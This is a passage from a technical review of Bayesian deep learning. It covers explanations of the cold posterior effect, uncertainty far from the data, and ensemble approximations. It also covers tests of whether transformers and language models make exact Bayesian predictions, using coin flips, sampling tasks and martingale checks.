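In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used careful MCMC sampling and found that the ordinary posterior predicted systematically worse than a single network trained in the usual way. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, lowering the temperature far below 1, the ordinary posterior's value, improved predictions significantly. They questioned the value of approximating the posterior more accurately if the posterior itself is poor.

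Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. In their own HMC runs on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the temperatures they tried, though colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error.

Augmentation can have this effect because it gives the network more information than the likelihood accounts for. If a photograph and its cropped and flipped copies carried as much information as two photographs, the right correction would be to square the likelihood. A temperature of T = 1/2 does this but also squares the prior, so cooling is only a rough correction. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* cites work by Nabarro and colleagues (2022) in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled way, so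 augmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Too much assumed label noise

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the usual priors overstate how noisy labels are. The people who compile datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 usually discard unclear images and check the labels, so if one person labels a digit "7", a second person will almost certainly agree. The prior should therefore favour functions that give one label a probability close to 1.

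Cooling favours such functions too. Suppose one function gives a training label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.90. At T = 1, that label raises the first function's weight relative to the second by a factor of 1.1. At T = 0.1, the factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. In a two-class model that Adlam and colleagues analysed, the implied chance that a second label would differ from the first fell from 2 per cent at T = 1 to about 0.4 per cent at T = 0.01.

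For regression with a Gaussian process, they show that the cold posterior is the exact posterior of a different model, with the prior variance and noise variance both multiplied by T. In the one-weight example, T = 0.5 gives a prior variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.125. The precisions add up to 2 + 8 = 10, so the posterior variance is 0.1, half the original. Tuning the temperature therefore amounts to tuning the model's assumptions. This exact equivalence does not hold for classification.

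They confirmed the role of noise with 100 synthetic observations whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the model assumed the correct value, T = 1 gave the best test log-likelihood. A colder posterior (T < 1) was best when the model assumed 1, and a warmer one (T > 1) was best when it assumed 0.01. The inference was exact, so only the wrong assumption could have moved the best temperature away from 1.

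### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has proposed more causes but has not settled on one. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found a cold posterior effect without data augmentation in deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action. Colder posteriors did better even on the game for which they had tuned the settings at T = 1. This is surprising because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty should explore too little.

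The researchers attribute the effect to wrong assumptions about the weights and the prediction errors. Trained weights had heavier tails than the Gaussian prior implies, and the prediction errors followed neither the usual Gaussian distribution nor the logistic one that others have proposed. Switching to a heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved performance. The posterior in these experiments came from an approximate sampler, so inference error could still account for part of the effect.

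Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that inference error alone can make predictions too uncertain. They study linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. Mean-field variational inference underestimates the uncertainty of the weights overall, but they prove that it overestimates the average uncertainty of predictions on inputs distributed like the training data.

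For example, a model might have two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and be trained on one observation at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with noise variance 0.25. The observation determines the sum of the weights fairly well but provides no information about their difference. Mean-field inference can't represent the resulting dependence between the weights and gives each one a variance of 0.2.

| Test input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature at which they match |
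|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5 |

Cooling moves the prediction closer to the exact one for familiar inputs and further from it for unfamiliar ones. The problem grows with the number of weights. With 1,024 weights and a single training input of length 1 whose prediction depends equally on all of them, the exact variance at that input falls from 1 to 0.2, but the mean-field variance falls only to 0.996.

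On real regression datasets with a fixed set of features, Odgers and colleagues calculated both posteriors and looked for the temperature that brought them closest. For ordinary test inputs, this temperature was below 1 on every dataset and by every distance they tried. It was always higher for out-of-distribution inputs, often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. When fitted to a simple curve, a network with 512 units per layer was much less certain near the training data than one with 16.

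The November 2026 study of prior choice compared seven inference methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, again without augmentation. The effect was strong for mean-field methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation, and weak for particle methods, which train several networks together while pushing them apart. This supports the view that inference plays a large part in the effect. However, a few networks that each sit near a peak may already resemble a cold posterior. Further cooling would then change little, even if the ordinary posterior were poor.

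A cold posterior's better score is evidence against the exact posterior only after someone has ruled out a bad approximation. If inference is exact and cooling still helps on average, as in the experiment with overstated noise, the model's assumptions should be checked.

### Exact inference far from the data

Users often expect a Bayesian model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that exact inference doesn't guarantee this. In its simplest example, a model allows only two functions, which differ at every input. A little data from a small region is enough to identify the right one. The model is then certain everywhere, even far from any data, and this certainty is justified if the model's assumptions are true.

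They then studied infinitely wide networks. Hron, Bahri and colleagues proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) that the posteriors of finite networks converge to the exact posterior of the infinite network as width grows. For common architectures, the infinite networks' uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved consistently with the infinite ones, so approximation error is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

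An extreme case is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one input and no biases. Every function it can represent passes through the origin and is a straight line on each side of it, and the two slopes are independent. One noiseless observation at x = 1 therefore fixes the prediction at x = 1,000 but leaves the prediction at x = −1 as uncertain as before. Biases make this behaviour less extreme, but the architecture still determines how far away an observation affects predictions.

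The Gaussian process in the earlier gap example behaves as users expect because its covariance depends only on the distance between inputs and shrinks as that distance grows. Some unusual networks, such as those with cosine activations, have a similar property. But D'Angelo and Henning argue that uncertainty far from the data trades off against good generalisation. For example, if a modeller knows that a curve is periodic, building this into the prior lets the model predict correctly far from its data, but also makes it confident there.

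On image benchmarks, HMC detects unfamiliar inputs reasonably well but not outstandingly. Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10 to pick out images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.88 for HMC, 0.85 for a deep ensemble and 0.99 for a specialised detector.

### Do weight priors favour functions that generalise?

Gelada and Buckman make a more general criticism in a blog post. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit a dataset in which some labels are wrong. Take a function f that is right everywhere, and a function g that fits all the training data but is wrong on new inputs. Both give the training data a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged:

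p(f | D) / p(g | D) = p(f) / p(g)

If the prior gives f and g similar probabilities, no amount of training data that both functions fit will show which to trust on a new input. They suspect that independent Gaussian priors on the weights have this problem, because such priors give nearby weights similar probabilities and training usually moves the weights only slightly, whether the labels are right or wrong. On this view, Bayesian networks may work in practice only because the approximations are far from the true posterior. They describe this part of the argument as speculation.

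The formula is correct, but the suspicion about Gaussian priors doesn't account for how many weight settings compute each function. Suppose all settings have the same prior density, but the region of settings that compute f is a million times as large as the region for g. Then f has a million times the prior probability of g. The architecture can therefore make some functions more probable than others in a way that the formula for the weight prior doesn't show.

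The HMC results also count against the suspicion. HMC did well on CIFAR-10, but its predictions on new images would have been poor if the posterior gave similar weight to functions that generalise and functions that don't. Its accuracy changed little across a wide range of prior variances. On the film reviews, its accuracy was 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 per cent with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 86.9 per cent with a logistic prior. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior.

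Wilson's note *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), which grew out of the same dispute, replies that the distinguishing feature of a Bayesian approach is averaging over many weight settings instead of choosing one. This is a good defence of averaging, and it applies to deep ensembles too. But a Bayesian average still needs a sensible prior, because the prior influences which settings count most. The failure on corrupted images supports that part of the criticism, because a prior that worked well on ordinary test images did badly once the inputs changed.

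### Adding detail around each ensemble member

A deep ensemble represents each peak of the posterior with a single network. A closer approximation would seem to need the spread around each peak as well. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding this spread improves predictions on four datasets: two of images, one of film-review sentences and one of molecules. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and built ensembles of up to 20.

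They added the spread with SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, or a more flexible version of that approximation. They also tried replacing each network's weights with their average from late in training, which adds no spread. The table gives each method's average rank by test log-likelihood, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

| Method | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 20 members |
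|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Averaged weights | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Laplace, flexible version | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Local detail clearly helps a single network, but with ten or more members the plain ensemble ranks best. Drawing more samples or weighting the members differently did not change this. In large ensembles, the added spread slightly improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but worsened predictions on familiar ones.

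Jordahn and colleagues measured benchmark scores rather than closeness to HMC, so their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that ensembles of SWAG models were closer to HMC than plain ensembles were. They caution that their approximations are crude and that they tuned each member separately.

Adding local detail around each ensemble member may not bring the approximation closer to the exact posterior. In the one-weight example, an ensemble with prior functions already has the exact posterior variance, 0.2, and adding a Laplace approximation with variance 0.2 around each member would double it to 0.4. Shrinking the added spread almost always improved the scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is consistent with such double counting. For SWAG ensembles of five or ten networks on CIFAR-10, an intermediate spread scored better than either the full spread or none.

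### Separating inference from assumptions

A fidelity check tests the inference, not the prior or the model. To test the prior or the model, a researcher has to keep the inference accurate and change one assumption at a time. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did this when they replaced the first-layer prior and kept using HMC.

The same experiment is hard to interpret when the inference is inaccurate. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, switching between Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors made little difference to any of the approximate methods. Fortuin and colleagues (2022), using stochastic-gradient MCMC, had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect. The choice of prior may matter little on these image datasets, or the approximations may be too crude for the prior to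 affect the predictions. Repeating the comparison with a near-exact posterior would show which explanation is right.

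## Can transformers and language models be checked against an exact posterior?

Researchers can check a transformer against an exact posterior if they train it on sequences they generated themselves, because they know the process behind the sequences and can calculate the exact prediction at every position. On some tasks, small transformers' predictions come within a thousandth of a nat of the exact ones. Nobody can calculate such a posterior for a language model trained on ordinary text, so researchers instead give these models problems with known answers, such as coin flips, or test whether their predictions are consistent with each other. Language models often fail both kinds of test.

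### A posterior over tasks instead of weights

A transformer is a network that takes in a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs probabilities for the next one. In earlier sections, the posterior was a distribution over a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed after training, and the posterior is over the hidden task that generated the sequence, such as the bias of a coin. The posterior predictive, q*, averages the next-token probabilities under each possible task, weighted by that task's probability given the sequence so far.

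For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in t flips, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 0.92 after ten heads in a row. If the coin's probability of heads can only be 0.2 or 0.8, the exact prediction after the same ten flips is 0.80. A network that matches the exact predictions must therefore have learned the prior from its training sequences.

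The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the log loss on the next token, and the exact posterior predictions q* minimize its expected value if every training sequence comes from a freshly drawn task. The next output in a given context then follows q*, so predicting any other distribution q raises the expected loss by KL(q* ‖ q). Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) point out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that this holds for every architecture. It doesn't show that a particular network can represent q* or that training will find it.

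### Ruling out possibilities one by one

To find out, Agarwal and colleagues generated random one-to-one mappings (bijections) between 20 input symbols and 20 output symbols. Each sequence reveals one pair at a time, and the network predicts the output for each new input. After k − 1 pairs, 21 − k outputs remain, all equally likely, so the exact entropy of the next output is log₂(21 − k) bits. One bit is 0.69 nats.

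| Pairs seen | Outputs left | Probability of each | Exact entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.050 | 4.32 bits |
| 1 | 19 | 0.053 | 4.25 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 3.32 bits |
| 18 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 bit |

There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible bijections, far too many for a network to memorise. A transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on new bijections.

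Entropy alone can't show that the predictions are right. With ten outputs left, a model could give 0.1 to each of the ten outputs that the sequence has already ruled out. It would have the correct entropy even though its predictions were always wrong. So Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the transformer's predictions and the exact ones, which was 0.00082 nats. A model that gave 0.08 per cent of its probability to outputs already ruled out, and was otherwise exact, would have about the same divergence.

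They ran a similar test with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and each state produces symbols with its own probabilities. Every sequence had new probabilities, which the transformer received at the start, and it had to update its prediction after each symbol. The KL divergence was 0.00011 nats. The paper also reports total variations of 0.027 for bijections and 0.018 for hidden Markov models. By Pinsker's inequality, the reported KL divergences imply total variations of at most 0.020 and 0.007, so at least some of the figures must be slightly wrong.

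The transformer was trained on hidden Markov sequences with 20 predictions each. Its entropy error was 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 bits on sequences with 30 predictions and 0.029 bits on those with 50. The error grew smoothly past the training length, which suggests that the network applies the same update at every step instead of a separate rule for each position. But the evidence at the longer lengths is weaker, because the paper reports the KL divergence only for the training length.

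A good match at the training length doesn't guarantee a good match at longer lengths. In another version, the researchers removed attention from the top two layers. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different positions. Without it in those layers, the entropy error was still only 0.0016 bits with 20 predictions, but 1.79 bits with 50.

They also compared architectures. LSTMs and Mamba compress the sequence so far into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can use attention to draw directly on every earlier position. The plain network has neither attention nor a memory. In the recall task, each network had to retrieve the partner of a given symbol from 16 pairs.

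| Architecture | Entropy error, bijections | Entropy error, hidden Markov models | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain network | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that inference consists of separate abilities and that each architecture has only some of them. An LSTM, for example, can track which outputs are no longer possible but can't follow a changing hidden state. The large failures support this conclusion, but the smaller differences may come from training. The transformer in this table has an error of 0.049 bits on hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of the paper's other transformer of nearly the same size, and this gap is much larger than the one between the transformer and Mamba. The researchers accept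 that the results show what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it can do.

### Networks that output posterior predictives

Prior-data fitted networks use this kind of training to make predictions on real datasets. Their developers choose a prior over datasets, generate many synthetic datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict a missing outcome from the rest of each dataset. A user then enters a real dataset as the context and gets an approximate posterior predictive distribution from a single pass through the network, without sampling weights.

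Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) studied how accurate this can be for Gaussian-process regression in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. The exact mean and variance come from a system of linear equations with one equation per data point. They construct a transformer in which each layer carries out one step of an iterative solver, and prove that its total variation distance from the exact prediction is at most a constant times

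e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

Here L is the number of layers, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is larger when the solver converges more slowly. The output layers add an error δ. The network's prediction is a set of probabilities for C intervals, and ε is the probability that the outcome falls outside all of them.

The first section's one-weight example shows what can go wrong with more data than in training. At x = 1, the exact prediction is 0.8. The solver starts at u = 0 and repeats the step

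u ← u + η(1 − 1.25u)

With a step size η of 0.5, it gives 0.50, 0.69 and 0.76, approaching 0.8. With ten observations of y = 1 at x = 1, the step becomes u ← u + η(10 − 10.25u). The exact prediction is now 0.98, but the same step size gives 5 and then −15.6. A network with a fixed step size suited to small datasets can therefore fail badly on larger ones.

Dividing by the sum of the attention weights, which is 10 here, fixes this. The step becomes u ← u + η(1 − 1.025u), and the solver converges again. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 64 to 128 data points. The networks made much larger errors outside that range without this normalisation, but remained stable from 40 to 200 points with it.

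Normalisation does not fully remove the limit. For a common smooth covariance function, the equations become harder to solve as data are added. In the theory, the error stays constant if the number of layers grows roughly in proportion to the number of data points. Trained networks with a fixed number of layers also became less accurate on larger datasets, though training on a wider range of dataset sizes helped.

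The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A prior-data fitted network closely followed a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento, except in areas with no nearby observations, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

### Do the network and the exact posterior fail in the same way?

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested transformers on data that broke the assumptions of their training. If a transformer has learned to predict like the exact posterior, it should make the same errors as that posterior when the assumptions are false.

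In their main example, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers change independently, and the next value of each depends only on its current value. Each number has its own table of probabilities for these changes, and both tables are new for every sequence. The exact posterior is calculated with this structure built in, so it covers two 8 × 8 tables instead of one 64 × 64 table. The researchers measured regret against a predictor that is given the tables.

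After training, the researchers shuffled the meanings of the 64 tokens. The two numbers that each token stood for in training no longer change independently, but the exact posterior is still calculated as if they do, and no amount of data can correct this. The researchers also ran tests in which they kept the meanings the same and replaced one or both tables partway through a sequence. Log loss adds up across independent numbers, so replacing both tables should increase it by exactly twice as much as replacing one.

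Another test used a different source and measured how much the order of the tokens helps prediction beyond their frequencies. For the transformer, this meant comparing it with a matching transformer trained on shuffled sequences.

| Test | Exact posterior | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 1,024 tokens with shuffled meanings | 2.299 bits | 2.309 bits |
| Extra regret from replacing both tables | 0.345 bits | 0.350 bits |
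| Gain from token order after 64 tokens | 0.262 bits | 0.263 bits |

The transformers also matched the exact posterior when a token appeared for the first time. In one source, all tokens tend to have the same successors, so what followed other tokens helps predict what follows a new one. The transformers' losses were within 0.015 bits of the exact posterior's. In a source without this shared tendency, the transformer correctly gave nearly equal probabilities to all 64 tokens.

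These tests are unusually demanding because the researchers calculated the size of each effect, not only its direction. But equal regret doesn't always imply equal predictions. When test sequences follow the training prior, the transformer's extra loss equals its average KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive, as on the Neural Testbed. This is no longer true once the source has changed. Feder and Urbanke also note that any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

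The match also depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. In a version where the pairing of numbers with tokens was new for each sequence, two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits after 1,024 tokens, worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040, close to the exact posterior's 0.038. The largest networks in the study had 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke caution that similar losses don't prove that a network calculates a posterior internally.

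### Language models and coin flips

A language model's training text doesn't come from a known prior over tasks, so there is no exact posterior to compare its predictions with. But a tester can give the model a problem simple enough to have an exact posterior.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and recorded the probability of heads that each model gave for the next flip. They compared this with the exact prediction under a uniform prior, which is (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t flips. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the different coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' predictions often moved too far toward 0 or 1.

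A model might deviate from this reference only because it has a different prior. For example, a strong prior belief that coins are fair, equivalent to having already seen 100 heads and 100 tails, would give a prediction of 0.42 after 25 heads in 100 flips, compared with 0.25 under the uniform prior. Predictions near 0 or 1 after a mixture of heads and tails are harder to explain this way, because they would require a prior that nearly rules out moderately biased coins. A different prior also can't easily explain why the models, especially the smaller ones, gave different predictions when they received all the flips in a single prompt, since the evidence about the coin was the same.

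In another task, the models used a user's film ratings to infer which of four types the user belonged to, and then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the rating better. Some gap from the exact answer was inevitable because the models received only the average ratings for each type, while the exact calculation used the full distributions. Samanta and colleagues nevertheless found that inferring the hidden task well doesn't guarantee a good predictive distribution.

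In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute the models' errors more to their priors than to their updates. The tested models that had no instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Example flips moved the predictions toward the right value, but even 100 flips did not remove the error completely.

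Gupta and colleagues described how the predictions changed over a sequence using a Bayesian update that multiplies the earlier counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Values of γ below 1 fit best. With γ = 0.9, the total count levels off at about ten flips, so the uncertainty about a fixed coin would stop shrinking. Forgetting old flips makes sense if the coin can change, and in this experiment it did, from 75 to 25 per cent heads halfway through. The good fit therefore doesn't show that the models update correctly for a fixed coin.

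### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

In other tests, the prompt specifies a distribution for the model to sample from. The correct next-token probabilities then follow from the prompt, without any inference from data.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. For five of six kinds of distribution, the model could name the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. But when the prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. Larger models of the same kind were no better at sampling from unfamiliar distributions. Training the small model to match specified distributions reduced the 0.678 to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value.

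A language model can therefore have two conflicting predictive distributions, one in what it writes and one in its next-token probabilities. A tester has to decide which to grade. The written one matters if a person reads the answer, and the next-token probabilities matter if a program uses the model to simulate outcomes.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* by Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) covers 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. The researchers asked each model for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions and tested whether the draws fit the requested distribution. When a model produced all the draws in one response, the median pass rate was 7 per cent and the highest was 40 per cent. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

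The test allowed a reasonable margin of error. For a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads, any share of heads between about 66 and 74 per cent would pass. A program that calls a random-number generator would solve the problem, and according to Zhao and colleagues, the usual practice is to ask models to write such code.

Models often fail because they give certain answers too frequently. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52 per cent. Results can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models simulated a fair coin almost perfectly in one language but nearly always gave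 the same result in another.

These results show bad next-token probabilities, but they provide little evidence about how a model learns from data. A model could update perfectly on observed flips and still favor typical answers when asked for a random number.

### Consistency without a known answer

Researchers can also test whether a model's predictions could come from a Bayesian predictor with some prior. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property, which means that its current prediction equals the average of its later predictions when it generates the intervening outcomes itself.

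With a uniform prior and one observed heads, the exact probability that the next flip is heads is 2/3. If the predictor generates heads for that flip, which has probability 2/3, its next prediction should be 3/4. If it generates tails, its next prediction should be 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which equals the original prediction. If the predictor instead gave 0.9 after the second heads, the average would be 0.77. Its average prediction would have risen without any new information, because it generated the second flip itself.

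Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave each model 50 coin flips and had it generate 25 or 100 more. The shorter continuations mostly agreed with a Bayesian reference, but the longer ones deviated more often. When they replaced the flips with numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. They concluded that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

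If the property holds, the same simulations also measure epistemic uncertainty. Each long continuation converges to its own frequency of heads, and the distribution of these frequencies across continuations is the posterior for the coin's bias. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, this distribution narrowed more slowly than it should have as the number of observed flips increased.

Newer tests in other settings showed smaller or temporary violations. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The average prediction drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers drawn separately from the model removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove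 it. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prior-data fitted networks, whose predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few steps and then stabilised.

*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the idea to models that reason before answering. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will change. If beliefs above 0.5 tend to rise and those below 0.5 tend to fall, the model is becoming more confident in its starting view regardless of the evidence.

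Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that inconsistency should be measured by how much it increases log loss, instead of treated as proof that a model isn't Bayesian. Suppose the exact probability is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order of the examples in the prompt. Averaging over the two orders gives exactly 0.7, while using a single order adds about 0.025 nats of log loss on average. This measure helps separate serious violations from trivial ones, but a user who gets only one of the two predictions still has the wrong probability.

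Passing a martingale test is also weak evidence of good predictions. A model that ignores its observations and always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes perfectly, because it behaves like a Bayesian predictor that is certain the coin is fair.

### From synthetic sequences to open-ended text

The synthetic experiments show that transformers can learn to make exact Bayesian predictions, but not that a language model does so when it answers a question or writes an essay. The argument that ordinary training leads to the exact posterior predictive assumes that every sequence is a fresh draw from a stable family of tasks. Feder and Urbanke expect that a model's predictions will no longer match the posterior predictive when the training data don't have this form.

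Language models are also trained further, for example to follow instructions, and this training isn't designed to make them predict text from a fixed source. Arabi and colleagues cite evidence that it moves a model's samples further from the specified distribution. In the coin-flip tests by Falck and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model came closer to satisfying the martingale property than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both of which had been trained to follow instructions.

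Open-ended answers are also harder to grade. A coin flip has only two outcomes, but a model can express the same medical opinion in thousands of ways. To get the probability of the opinion, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and would still have no exact posterior to compare the total with.

Failing to match a known posterior on a synthetic task doesn't prove that a model can't do so in natural language either, because the failure may come from how the researchers trained it. The large gap between Agarwal and colleagues' two transformers suggests that training can cause such a failure. If it does, their argument that a model that fails in the simple setting must also fail in natural language is too strong.

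Even exact posterior predictions can be poor when their assumptions fail, as in the test with shuffled tokens. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to have the same problem with text unlike their training data, no matter how long the prompt is.
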